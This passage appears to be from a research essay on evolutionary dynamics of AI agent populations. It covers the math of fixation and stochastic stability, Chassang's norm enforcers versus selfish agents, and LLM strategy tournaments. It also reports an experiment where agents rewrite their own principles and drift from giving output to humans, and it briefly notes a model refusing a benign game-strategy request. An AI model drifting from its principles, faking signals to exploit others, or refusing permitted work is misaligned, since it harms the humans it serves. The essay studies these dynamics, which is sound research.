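Tit-for-tat agents need to make up 1/18 of the population, about 5.6%, before they do as well as permanent defectors. A lone tit-for-tat agent therefore dies out under the replicator dynamics. But Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues showed in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* that its chance of taking over a finite population can be higher than a neutral mutant's.

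Suppose an agent's fitness is 0.9 plus a tenth of its average payoff from the repeated donation game. A lone tit-for-tat agent then has a fitness of 0.8, while the defectors have about 0.9. In a population of 100, the tit-for-tat agent's descendants still take over about 4.4% of the time, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant, because they only have to reach seven agents by luck before selection favors them. In a population of 900 they would have to reach 52, and their chance of taking over is slightly below the neutral mutant's 1 in 900. Nowak and colleagues found that, for a wide range of payoffs, cooperation starts most easily in populations of intermediate size, since helping a competitor is a serious disadvantage in a very small population and selection against rare cooperators is too strong in a very large one.

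They also found a simple rule for when payoffs have only a slight effect on fitness. Suppose two types each do best against their own kind, so that a mutant needs some share x* of the population to break even. In a large population, selection favours the mutant's takeover if x* is below 1/3. In terms of payoffs, the condition is

a + 2b > c + 2d

where mutants earn a against mutants and b against residents, and residents earn c against mutants and d against residents. Payoffs against residents count double because every takeover has to pass through the early stages, when nearly all partners are residents. For tit-for-tat among defectors, the left side is 20 − 2 = 18 and the right side is 3, so the condition holds easily. The exact version for small populations shows that three agents are enough.

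*Universality of weak selection* (2010) reports that the one-third rule holds for a very large family of evolutionary processes, though it also discusses exceptions. A more important limit is that the rule applies only when payoffs have a slight effect on fitness. When the effect is strong, stability in a finite population depends on the ordinary ESS condition, according to *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014). In the example above, where payoffs count for a tenth of fitness, the rule fails by the time the population reaches 900 agents.

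Nowak and colleagues used these results to define an ESS for finite populations. A single mutant must be less fit than the residents, and its fixation probability must be below 1/N. Permanent defection meets the first condition against tit-for-tat but fails the second when payoffs affect fitness only slightly. Tit-for-tat meets both conditions against defectors, but an unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat agents is still neutral, so drift can still undermine tit-for-tat.

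Under the one-third rule, the fraction of output that norm enforcers give to humans, h, affects whether selection favours a takeover by selfish agents (misaligned agents that trade with anyone). Selfish agents break even with enforcers when they make up (1 − h)/(2 − h) of the population, which is one-third when h is one-half. If enforcers gave more than half their output to humans, the break-even point would fall below one-third, and selection would favour a selfish mutant's takeover in a large population where payoffs mattered only slightly.

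### When mutations never stop

A takeover isn't permanent if another mutant can reverse it. To find out where a population spends its time in the long run, one has to compare takeovers in both directions. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, provide a simple method for agents that copy one another. If mutations are rare enough, each mutant either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so the population nearly always consists of a single type. It moves from all-B to all-A at a rate equal to the rate at which A mutants appear multiplied by the chance that one of them takes over. With two types and equal mutation rates, the share of time the population spends as all-A is therefore

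ρ_A / (ρ_A + ρ_B)

where ρ_A is the fixation probability of one A among Bs, and ρ_B that of one B among As. With more types, the calculation uses the same ingredients for every pair and ignores what happens when three types are present at once.

DeepMind researchers have used this method to compare AI systems. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) treats versions of game-playing programs such as AlphaGo as competing types and their win rates as payoffs. It ranks each version by how much time an imagined population would spend using it. Mutation is used only to produce the ranking, so this isn't evidence that real agents evolve in the same way.

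How rare mutations have to be depends on the game. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) notes that if two types can coexist, the mutation rate must be on the order of e^(−N)/√N or lower. The rate must be this low because coexisting types take so long to replace one another. The limit is about 1 in 70,000 for ten agents and unrealistically small for a hundred. The requirement is less strict when each type does best against its own kind, as norm enforcers and selfish agents do.

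*Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008) studies which of two types, A or B, is more common on average when mutation is equally likely in both directions. For a wide class of processes, the answer is the same at any mutation rate and any strength of selection. In a large population, A is more common if a + b > c + d, where A earns a against A and b against B, and B earns c against A and d against B. If each type does best against its own kind, this condition means that A breaks even at a share below one-half. Tit-for-tat is therefore more common than permanent defection when only those two compete, because its payoffs add up to 19 and permanent defection's add up to 3. Selfish agents are more common than norm enforcers, with totals of 1 and 1 − h, however little the enforcers give to humans.

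Economists reached a related conclusion by counting mutations. The ESS test introduces a single batch of mutants. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) instead allowed mutations in every period, and found that this drastically reduces the set of equilibria. The same year, H. Peyton Young called the surviving states *stochastically stable*. A population spends almost all its time in these states as the chance of a random change approaches zero (*Coalitional stochastic stability*, 2008).

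*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) gives an example of this counting. Everyone earns 8 if all agents use convention 1 and 6 if all use convention 2. When two partners use different conventions, the one using convention 1 gets nothing and the other gets 4. Each agent switches to whichever convention would have done better against the others' last choices. In a large population, about 40% of agents must mutate at once to move everyone from convention 1 to convention 2, and about 60% to move them back. When mutations are very rare, 60% of agents are vastly less likely to mutate at once than 40%, so the population spends nearly all its time in convention 2, even though everyone earns less there. A stochastically stable outcome, like an ESS, therefore isn't necessarily a good one.

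### Why norm enforcers lose in the long run

Chassang proved that norm enforcers, which refuse to trade with any agent that doesn't follow all their rules, resist a small group of mutants in a very large population. He then asked how norm enforcers fare against selfish agents in a Moran process with N farms.

Both types trade only with their own kind. If k farms are selfish, each of them therefore has a fitness of k/N, while each enforcer has a fitness of (1 − h)(N − k)/N. The ratio of an enforcer's fitness to a selfish farm's is

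(1 − h)(N − k)/k

Multiplying the first j of these ratios gives R(j) = (1 − h)^j times the number of ways of choosing j items from N − 1. By the binomial theorem, adding up all the R's, including the initial 1, gives (2 − h)^(N−1). One selfish mutant therefore takes over a population of enforcers with probability

(2 − h)^−(N−1)

A single enforcer takes over a selfish population with probability [(1 − h)/(2 − h)]^(N−1), which is (1 − h)^(N−1) times the probability of the reverse takeover. So when mutations are rare, enforcers make up the population at most a fraction (1 − h)^(N−1) of the time in the long run.

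| Human share (h) | Selfish mutant takes over 10 farms | Enforcers' share of time, 10 farms | Selfish mutant takes over 100 farms | Enforcers' share of time, 100 farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 28% | 3 in 10²⁸ | 0.003% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 12% | 5 in 10²⁶ | 3 in 10¹⁰ |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4 in 10¹⁸ | 2 in 10³⁰ |

In the columns for 100 farms, a selfish mutant has almost no chance of taking over when h = 0.5, yet the population consists of enforcers almost none of the time. Both are true because the long-run share depends on two waiting times, and enforcers take far longer to return than to be replaced.

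Suppose one mutant appears for every ten million replacements, and the system makes a million replacements a second. A population of ten enforcers that give half their output would last about six minutes on average. The selfish population that followed would last a little over two days, so enforcers would hold the population only 0.2% of the time. A hundred enforcers would last about 86 billion years, several times the age of the universe. The selfish population after them would last far longer, but this has little practical importance.

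We think the expected lifetime is therefore a better guide for a developer than the long-run share, at least when mutants are rare and arrive one at a time. Chassang's theorem shows that norm enforcement isn't stochastically stable in large populations. This is a real warning about very small populations, but in a large one it mainly shows that enforcers wouldn't come back if they ever disappeared. The finite-population ESS has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure how hard it would be for enforcers to return. Ten enforcers satisfy it because a selfish mutant's chance of taking over is 2.6%, below the 10% chance for a neutral mutant.

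### When mutation is frequent

Agents that rewrite their instructions after every task may mutate too often for any of these waiting times to apply. The number of enforcers can then collapse even without bad luck. The following calculation is ours, not Chassang's. It keeps the fitnesses above but assumes a very large population in which new copies replace all the agents each generation. After each replacement, a fraction ε of the enforcers turn selfish, and no selfish agent turns back.

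Let x be the share of enforcers. Selection changes it to

(1 − h)x² / [(1 − h)x² + (1 − x)²]

and mutation then multiplies this by 1 − ε. Apart from x = 0, the share stays constant only if

(2 − h)x² − [2 + (1 − ε)(1 − h)]x + 1 = 0

This equation has a real solution only if the square of the term in brackets is at least 4(2 − h), which simplifies to

ε ≤ (√(2 − h) − 1) / (√(2 − h) + 1)

Above a critical mutation rate, selection can't remove selfish agents as fast as mutation creates them, whatever the starting mix of agents. This rate is about 10.1% when enforcers give half their output and 14.6% when they give a fifth.

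Starting with only enforcers and repeating the two steps confirms this for h = 0.5. At a mutation rate of 9%, the enforcers' share settles at 87%. At 11%, it is still 78% after ten generations, but it falls to 46% after 17 and below 5% after 19. Someone watching only this share would see a slow decline that seemed to level off, then a collapse within a few generations.

The collapse also begins well before selfish agents reach the tipping point of one-third. For enforcers that give half their output, it begins at about 18% when the mutation rate is at its critical value, because each new generation of mutants adds to the invasion.

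Enforcers have a smaller margin of safety in a finite population, because their share also fluctuates by chance. At a mutation rate of 9%, they decline for good if their share falls below 76%, which is 11 percentage points below its usual level. In a population of 100, chance alone moves the share by about four points in a typical generation, so it would probably fall that far before long.

The outcome depends on how often agents mutate relative to how often selection replaces them. If new copies replace only a tenth of the agents in each round, while all of them can mutate, the critical rate for h = 0.5 drops from 10.1% to 1.1%. Agents that revise their own principles every day could easily exceed that rate in a market that takes months to drive out a bad performer. Developers could respond by making revisions rarer, replacing agents faster, or restoring the original instructions in some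 agents.

### Enforcers that wait for a majority

The formulas for norm enforcers also show why they can't return once the population is selfish. The few that appear refuse nearly every trade and then give away part of what they produce. Chassang proposes a *pragmatic* norm enforcer, which does these things only when its own type is common enough to make up for the losses.

A pragmatic agent acts on the share p of pragmatic agents in the population:

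- Below a first threshold, it trades with everyone and gives humans nothing.
- Above that threshold, it refuses to trade with other types but still gives nothing.
- Above a second threshold, it also starts giving, and the amount rises with p until it reaches the full share h.

Chassang proves that with two types and rare mutations, pragmatic agents make up the whole population at least half the time, whatever its size, if both thresholds are high enough. The first must be at least 1/2, and the second must be at least as high as both the first and 1/(2 − h). When h = 0.5, this means giving can't start until at least two-thirds of agents are pragmatic.

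These conditions ensure that a pragmatic agent is never less fit than a selfish one. Below the first threshold the two behave identically, so pragmatic agents can spread by drift. Once pragmatic agents refuse to trade with other types, each completes a fraction p of its trades and a selfish agent completes 1 − p, so the majority type has an advantage. When pragmatic agents start giving, each keeps at least (1 − h)p, which is at least 1 − p when p ≥ 1/(2 − h).

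The guarantee of one-half is very conservative. In a numerical check, Chassang set the first threshold at 50%, had giving start at 85%, and let it reach half of output at 95%. With these thresholds and ten farms, his formulas put pragmatic agents in control 99% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ordinary norm enforcers. A selfish mutant takes over ten pragmatic farms 0.15% of the time. A lone pragmatic agent takes over ten selfish farms about 14% of the time, more often than a neutral mutant would.

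A larger population also helps pragmatic agents both take over and resist displacement. In a selfish population of 100, a lone pragmatic agent has about a 1.8% chance of taking over, whereas an ordinary enforcer's chance is about 6 in 10⁴⁸. A hundred pragmatic agents would be even harder to displace than a hundred ordinary enforcers.

In a numerical check, Chassang added a third type, an altruist that gives to humans but trades with anyone. This type matters because enforcers might lose their rules about trade before they stop giving. He used 30 farms, replaced 12 of them each round, and varied the mutation rate from 0.1% to 10%. As mutation became rarer, ordinary enforcers still had little weight in the long run, while pragmatic ones remained much more robust.

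Humans get less from pragmatic agents while those agents are struggling. With Chassang's thresholds, a population that is 80% pragmatic gives humans nothing. People who depended on the agents' output might not survive a long wait for the majority to recover, and nothing in the model makes the agents care about that.

Pragmatic agents also need to know how common they are, and the proof assumes that they do. If they had to infer this from how much other agents give, a population made up entirely of pragmatic agents could get stuck. Once all of them had stopped giving, they would look selfish to each other and have no reason to start again. Selfish agents would also have an incentive to fake a signal that pragmatic agents were common, because enforcers that wrongly believe they are a large majority give away output and refuse trades they need. Chassang tested a version that relied on visible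 signals, using agents that ran on language models, and the results only partly supported the theory.

### Mutation that favours weaker rules

So far, mutation has been as likely to turn an enforcer selfish as to turn a selfish agent into an enforcer, except in our calculation, where it went only one way. Chassang thinks equal rates are probably too optimistic, because a written principle about sharing with humans can be weakened, qualified or forgotten in many ways, while few changes would restore the exact rule that was lost. But he notes that language models are trained on a lot of text about business ethics and charity, so they might sometimes reintroduce such a principle unprompted.

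When mutations are rare and enforcers become selfish B times as often as selfish agents become enforcers, the odds of finding a population of enforcers fall by a factor of B. For ten ordinary enforcers that give half their output, the odds are 1 to 512 even without this bias. Mutation would have to favour enforcement by 512 to 1 for the population to consist of enforcers half the time. With a hundred agents, the required bias would be about 6 × 10²⁹ to 1, which no training process could produce.

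In a population of ten, the odds favour pragmatic agents by about 94 to 1. If mutation were biased 100 to 1 towards selfishness, pragmatic agents would dominate slightly less than half the time. With twenty agents, the odds in their favour rise to about 35,000 to 1, and they would dominate more than 99% of the time despite the same bias. A large population therefore lets selection overcome biased mutation, if selection favours the desired type.

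An example from Fudenberg and Imhof shows the same thing with three types, each stable against small invasions by the others. With ten agents and equal mutation rates, the whole population is of the second type 6% of the time. If that type mutates a hundred times less often than the others, the share rises to 87%. With fifty agents, the same change raises the share only from almost zero to 0.4%.

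Mutation rates may also depend on how well the agents are doing. Bergin and Lipman argue that if mutations represent experiments, agents should experiment less when they already earn the highest possible payoff. In their game with two conventions, the more profitable one takes fewer mutations to upset. It can still win in the long run if agents mutate less than 0.1% of the time in or near it and 1% of the time elsewhere. More generally, they prove that suitable small mutation rates for each state can make almost any long-run outcome of the process without mutation the predicted one.

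Stochastic stability therefore can't give a single answer without a theory of where mutations come from. Developers control some of the mutation rates, so they could freeze the agents' principles while the population is behaving well and encourage changes only when it isn't. This would lengthen the good periods and shorten the bad ones. Competition may have the opposite effect, however, if high earnings let agents experiment more or if rivals' successes prompt everyone to rewrite their instructions.

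### Many copies that change at once

The 86-billion-year estimate for a hundred enforcers also assumes that they change independently. Real agents often share a model, so one faulty update can change thousands of them on the same day. *Coalitional stochastic stability* similarly argues that the standard theory can give unrealistic results where players might change strategies in groups.

Suppose a hundred enforcers each give half their output, so that 34 selfish agents are enough to tip the population. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of turning selfish in a given period, the chance that 34 do so at once is about 3 in 10⁴². Now suppose the agents run on five models, twenty on each, and each model has a 1% chance per period of receiving an update that makes all its agents selfish. Two such updates in the same period are enough, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,000. If one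 model runs forty of the agents, a single bad update to that model is enough, so the chance is at least 1 in 100.

The expected number of selfish agents that appear each period is the same in all three cases. The cases differ in how many independent changes have to coincide, which depends on the number of separate lineages and the size of the largest ones. Adding a thousand agents that run on the same five models would not make the population safer against a bad update.

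Likewise, N in the Moran process counts the units that people or markets copy separately. If customers choose among ten agent configurations, and each configuration has a hundred instances that always change together, the population has a thousand agents but behaves more like one with ten. A single selfish variant would then have a 2.6% chance of taking over, as it does with ten farms, rather than the negligible chance it would have among a thousand agents copied separately.

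A shared update can also restore enforcement in a selfish population by pushing it past its tipping point, but at h = 0.5 the update would have to reach more than two-thirds of the agents. One developer, or several acting together, would need to control that many agents and have a reason to update them.

Developers can reduce the danger by releasing each update to a small group of agents first. If 10% of agents receive a version that has stopped giving to humans, norm enforcers will refuse to trade with those agents, whose output will fall. The developer can then withdraw the version before it reaches a third of the population. But this works only if the developer treats the lost trades as a sign that the update is faulty. A developer who blamed the enforcers might remove their rules instead.

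## What happened when strategies written by language models competed?

The theory takes the payoffs between types as given. Researchers measure these payoffs for language models by having the models play games or write strategies for the games, and then apply a selection rule to the scores. These experiments test cooperation among agents. Humans don't get a share of the output in any of the games, so a population that does well in them might still be misaligned.

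Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, introduced a method that later studies reused. They asked models for complete strategies, because models that choose one move at a time often miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. ChatGPT-4o then turned each written strategy into a program, and the programs played a prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 rounds. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned 5 while the cooperator earned 0.

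Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. The "Default" prompt described the game directly. Under "Prose", the model first planned for a situation such as a trade negotiation, and only then adapted its plan to the game. Under "Refine", the model criticised its Default strategy and rewrote it.

Selection acted on the three attitudes rather than on individual strategies. For each match, an agent drew a strategy at random from those written for its attitude, which for an aggressive agent meant one of 25. Twelve agents all played one another, and a Moran process without mutation copied them in proportion to their payoffs until only one attitude was left. With ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, aggressive agents that started as a third of the population took over in 4% to 19% of runs.

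Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models, running each condition 500 times. The models were GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two from Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some populations started with four agents of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive agents and two of each other kind. In the noisy conditions, each move had a 10% chance of flipping. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and prompt, aggressive agents took over this often:

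| Aggressive share at the start | Without noise (range) | With noise (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 13% (2–27%) | 29% (14–40%) |
| 67% | 42% (12–65%) | 65% (52–77%) |

The 77% takeover rate came from Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Prose prompt. It is only 10 percentage points above the 67% expected from the same starting population if aggressive agents had no advantage. The paper reports that two of the twelve combinations exceeded 67% with noise, but its figures show three.

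Cooperative agents did best with GPT-5.4 Mini and the Refine prompt, where they took over in 70% of runs when starting from equal shares. But in most combinations of model and prompt, cooperative and neutral agents behaved so similarly that which one took over was largely a matter of chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Default prompt, each took over in about 49% of runs.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the "cooperative bias" of earlier models persists. The game itself probably causes some of this bias, since 1,000 rounds with the same partner strongly favour reciprocity whoever writes the strategies. The models may also be bad at writing aggressive strategies. When Willis and colleagues entered model-written strategies in a tournament against eleven standard programs written by people, the cooperative and neutral ones did well and the aggressive ones did poorly.

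### Can a rare aggressive agent invade?

Neither starting mix tests invasion, because even the smaller aggressive group makes up a third of the population. But Zúñiga Bolívar also published the average payoffs between attitudes without noise, and these allow a direct test. The calculations here are ours. Among cooperative residents, a rare aggressive agent earns less than they do by the following amounts:

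| | Default | Prose | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 36% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 30% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 34% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 64% | 18% | 50% |

The aggressive agent therefore has negative invasion fitness in all twelve cases. This remains true in a population of twelve, where the agent can't play itself. It could still take over by luck. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the payoffs imply that a single aggressive agent would replace eleven cooperative ones about 0.2% of the time under Default and 5% under Refine, compared with 8.3% for a neutral mutant.

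Cooperative agents can also invade an aggressive population in nine of the twelve cases, since they earn more from aggressive agents than those agents earn from one another. The clearest exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Prose prompt. There, aggressive agents earn 1.290 from each other and 1.796 from cooperative agents, while cooperative agents earn 0.985 from aggressive agents and 2.574 from each other. If a share x of the population is cooperative, cooperative agents earn more when

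2.574x + 0.985(1 − x) > 1.796x + 1.290(1 − x)

which requires x to be above about 28%. So a cooperative population could absorb an invasion of up to 72%, but a few cooperators could not win back a population that had already become aggressive. The threshold is 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Prose and 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with Refine.

This doesn't show that the cooperative agents are evolutionarily stable. The invader in the calculation is an average of 25 strategies, all written without information about the residents. The best of the 25 might do better, as might a strategy written to exploit the residents' programs. Willis and colleagues drew strategies at random so that selection wouldn't favor one strategy over another with the same attitude, but this also meant that no single successful aggressive strategy could spread.

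### What self-refinement and noise change

Self-refinement reduced the aggressive agent's disadvantage in all four models. Willis and colleagues had found the same with ChatGPT-4o and attributed it to aggressive strategies cooperating more after revision. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive agents earned 1.00 per round from one another under Default and 2.43 under Refine.

Some takeovers by "aggressive" agents are worse than others. A population of Claude's refined aggressors earns about a fifth less than a population of its cooperators would, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's Prose aggressors earn half as much as its cooperators would. But restrained aggressors are also harder to drive out, as Ely and Szentes found for machines that made only slightly too many copies of themselves.

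Noise helps aggressive agents in a different way, by narrowing the payoff gap between them and cooperative agents. Willis and colleagues published payoffs with and without noise for six combinations of model (ChatGPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and prompt, so the same invasion test can be run on each. A rare aggressive agent still earns less than cooperative residents in all six, but noise cuts the gap by about half or more. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the Refine prompt, the gap falls from 0.68 per round to 0.03.

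Willis and colleagues suggest that noise makes aggression harder to detect, because an unexpected defection might be a mistake. Noise also lowers the residents' payoffs against each other, from 2.99 to 2.07 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Default cooperators, which suggests that accidental defections set off long bouts of retaliation.

We think this also explains the 2026 results. With noise, aggressive agents took over the population 29% of the time from a one-third start and 65% of the time from a two-thirds start, close to what chance alone would produce. Noise mostly removes the cooperators' advantage, so the starting mix matters more. Noise may affect newer models less, since it lowered cooperative takeovers by about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Zúñiga Bolívar notes that this difference could be due to chance.

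### Do different companies' models behave differently?

When each type of agent started with an equal share of the population, under the Default prompt and without noise, aggressive agents took over in 14% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 2% with each of the other three models. Each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so a difference in coding ability could look like a difference in cooperation.

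Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, removed this difficulty by having GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for four Chinese models. Aggressive agents took over in 1% of runs with Qwen3-Max, 2% with Kimi K2.5, 8% with GLM-5.1 and 9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average is 5%, the same as for the four American models. Which company made a model therefore seems to matter more than which country it came from.

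A rare aggressive agent also fails against cooperative residents in all twelve combinations of a Chinese model and a prompt. With Qwen3-Max and the Default prompt, aggressive agents earn 1.004 per round from cooperative ones, which is what a permanent defector earns from tit-for-tat over 1,000 rounds (5 in the first round, then 1 in each of the other 999). GLM-5.1 with the Prose prompt was the most vulnerable combination. Its cooperative agents must make up about 29% of the population to grow against aggressive ones, and aggressive agents took over in 80% of noisy runs from the two-thirds start.

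Zúñiga Bolívar also had DeepSeek V4 rewrite the code for about a tenth of the strategies. The rate of aggressive takeovers changed by at most 4 points. But cooperative agents now won most often in nine of the twelve combinations, up from six, because they had been nearly tied with the neutral agents. Such a count is too sensitive to small changes to be used for ranking models.

Running the Moran process 500 times reduces the effect of luck during selection, but each combination uses only one set of 75 strategies. The differences between companies may therefore be partly due to chance in which strategies their models wrote. In the first version of the study of American models, two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets were incomplete, with 21 and 7 strategies. Replacing them changed the most common winner under Refine from neutral to cooperative.

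### When models choose each move

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models choose their own moves instead of writing programs. Most of their tournaments began with 24 agents, two for each of ten standard strategies and two language models. The payoffs were the same as above, but each match had a fixed probability of ending after any round. After each phase, the number of agents of each type changed in proportion to the square of that type's relative score.

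With these payoffs, tit-for-tat resists permanent defection only if the chance of another round is above 50%. In one tournament where the chance was 25%, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini on 96%. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, and the tournament ended with 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens by defecting. Gemini's defection was in line with its prompt, which told the models to maximise their scores. When the chance of another round was 90%, both models cooperated on more than 80% of their moves.

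When the chance was 75%, the population of newer models and standard strategies didn't change. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an "equilibrium sweet spot", but rounding may explain much of this stability. A type with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain a third copy, so smaller advantages had no effect.

Another tournament came closer to testing repeated invasion. The experimenters kept reintroducing an agent that defected at random half the time, and after the first phase it never had more than one copy in the population. However, an agent that plays at random is a weak invader.

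The models' behavior suggests that an agent that always defects might do better. In a tournament that included three language models, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63% of the time after its partner had exploited it and 40% of the time after both had defected. By our calculation, a constant defector would earn about 3.3 per round against an agent that behaved this way, while the residents earned about 3 from each other, so the defector could invade. GPT-4o mini cooperated less often after a defection, and a defector would earn only about 2.4 per round from it. These estimates assume that the models respond only to the last round, but they could see up to twenty earlier moves and might have stopped cooperating with a partner that never did. The experimenters ran each tournament only once, and all these models are now old.

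### Generosity passed down by advice

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents never met the same partner twice, so they rarely had reason to fear retaliation from their current partner. Each of the twelve agents started with 10 units. In every round, half of them chose how much to give to a partner, who received twice that amount. Donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's earlier partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

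After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Over ten generations, average wealth rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, did not reliably rise among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and fell slightly among GPT-4o agents.

Cooperation among Claude agents depended on how generous the first generation was. It grew in the three runs where the first agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average, and failed in the two where they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to locate one.

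In another version of the game, donors could also spend some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. With this option, only Claude's agents became richer on average, although they punished in just 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

It is unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, this difference is a transmission effect, which could raise or lower cooperation even if survival were random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* addresses this problem in a different setting by including a comparison condition without selection.

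### Groups too large for retaliation

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic results. Six models wrote "collective" and "exploitative" strategies for games played in groups of 4 or 64. In the public goods game, each contribution doubles in value and the group shares it equally. A contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of 4, but only about 3% in a group of 64. It also can't withhold its contribution from defectors alone, so retaliation hurts everyone.

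The population had 512 users, each with a model and one of the two attitudes. In each generation, the 64 most successful users kept their choices. The others copied users with high payoffs, with a 10% chance of mutation. In groups of 64, an exploitative type was the most common at the end of every run in all three games. In groups of 4, exploitative types also prevailed in two games, but collective types prevailed in all 100 runs of the third, which was about harvesting a shared resource.

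The February 2026 version of the paper reports that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes when told to be exploitative. This may be partly because they follow instructions better. Mistral 7B, one of the older models, wrote almost the same strategies whether the prompt asked for collective or exploitative behaviour, so asking it to exploit others did little harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote very different strategies for the two prompts, and groups of its exploitative agents earned the minimum possible in the public goods game. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did well in that game even when every user asked for exploitation, so better reasoning doesn't necessarily make models less cooperative.

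Exploitative agents were less dominant in a revised version that used three recent models and a different imitation rule. In one set of runs, collective types made up 19% to 54% of the population in groups of 4 and 9% to 20% in groups of 64. The collective types' shares generally fell when users were more responsive to differences in payoff.

### Why do the results conflict?

Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the newer generation of models may be more cooperative, because GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four American models, whereas GPT-4o came last in the donor game. But Willis and colleagues had tested GPT-4o in the prisoner's dilemma, and its aggressive agents rarely took over when the population started with equal shares of each type. Since GPT-4o did well in one experiment and badly in the other, the set-up must account for at least some of the difference.

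One such difference is what the experimenters asked for. In the donor game, they told agents to maximise their own resources, so any cooperation had to emerge from that goal. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, they requested aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, then used selection to see which performed best. A model can write excellent cooperative strategies on request and still not choose to cooperate when told to maximise its own score. The wording of the scenario also matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for academic researchers deciding whether to share their findings, but it complied when the scenario involved commercial engineers.

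The selection rules also differ. The Moran process replaces one agent at a time and adds no new types. In the donor game, half the agents leave at once and their replacements revise the advice they inherit, so the model's own tendencies have more influence. In the experiment with 512 users, most of the population copies others in every generation.

But we suspect that the structure of the game matters most. Cooperation did best where agents played the same partner for a long time and could retaliate against that partner alone. It did worst in large groups where agents couldn't retaliate against one member without affecting the others. A firm's purchasing agent that deals with the same supplier's agent every day is in roughly the first situation. Thousands of assistants sharing a service with limited capacity are in the second, because each gains by making more requests and none can slow down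 only the agents that overuse it.

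## What happened when agents could rewrite their own principles?

Chassang ran his farming game with language-model agents that decide each round how much of their output to give to humans, and that revise their own written rules as they go. In the experiments described above, none of the games set aside a share for humans, and most of the strategies stayed as a model had first written them.

### A hundred farms

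OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made every decision for 100 farms, half of them growing barley and half hops. Each farm had a constitution, a list of up to ten principles, which was also its only memory. In each of 100 rounds, a farm did four things:

1. It planted one of two seeds on offer. Yields ran from 0 to 5, and the farm had to learn which colours did well.
2. It met a random grower of the other crop, saw that partner's rules about sharing and trade, and accepted or refused to trade.
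3. It divided its beer between humans and its own expansion.
4. It revised its constitution.

Forty farms then died. As in the theoretical version of the game, growers won the vacant land in proportion to what they had spent on expansion, and each new farm inherited the winner's constitution.

The revision had two parts. First, there was a 25% chance that the model would pick one of the constitution's slots, filled or empty, and write a new principle there using only the farm's latest results. Then it revised every farm's whole list of principles. It was prompted to keep existing principles unless it could merge them without losing information, and to add new observations, especially about seeds.

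All 100 farms in a run began with the same constitution. Chassang compared four, with ten runs of each:

- *Altruists* had a rule to return at least half their beer to humans, and a tip to avoid rotten seeds.
- *Simple enforcers* also refused partners that didn't commit to returning at least 40%.
- *Norm enforcers* also refused partners that weren't selective about their own partners, "including a rule like this one".
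- *Pragmatic enforcers* adjusted these rules to their surroundings. They returned 50% if their partner had committed to sharing and 30% if it hadn't. They applied all their trade restrictions only if the average farm had returned more than 40% in the previous round. Otherwise they required only that a partner return something.

| Starting constitution | Alignment | Beer to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
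|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Simple enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Alignment here is effectively the share of all beer that went to humans. If every trade had succeeded and every farm had kept giving half, humans would have received about 8,600 units. Pragmatic enforcers delivered about half of that, and altruists just over a quarter.

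Norm enforcers gave humans a larger fraction of what they produced than simple enforcers did, but they produced 17% less because they refused more trades. As a result, humans got only 60 units more from norm enforcers, a difference of under 2% that could easily be chance (p = 0.86). The difference in alignment between the two is only suggestive (p = 0.06). Pragmatic enforcers gave humans about a quarter more than either (p ≈ 0.05), although they refused about as many trades as norm enforcers.

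### How the principles wore away

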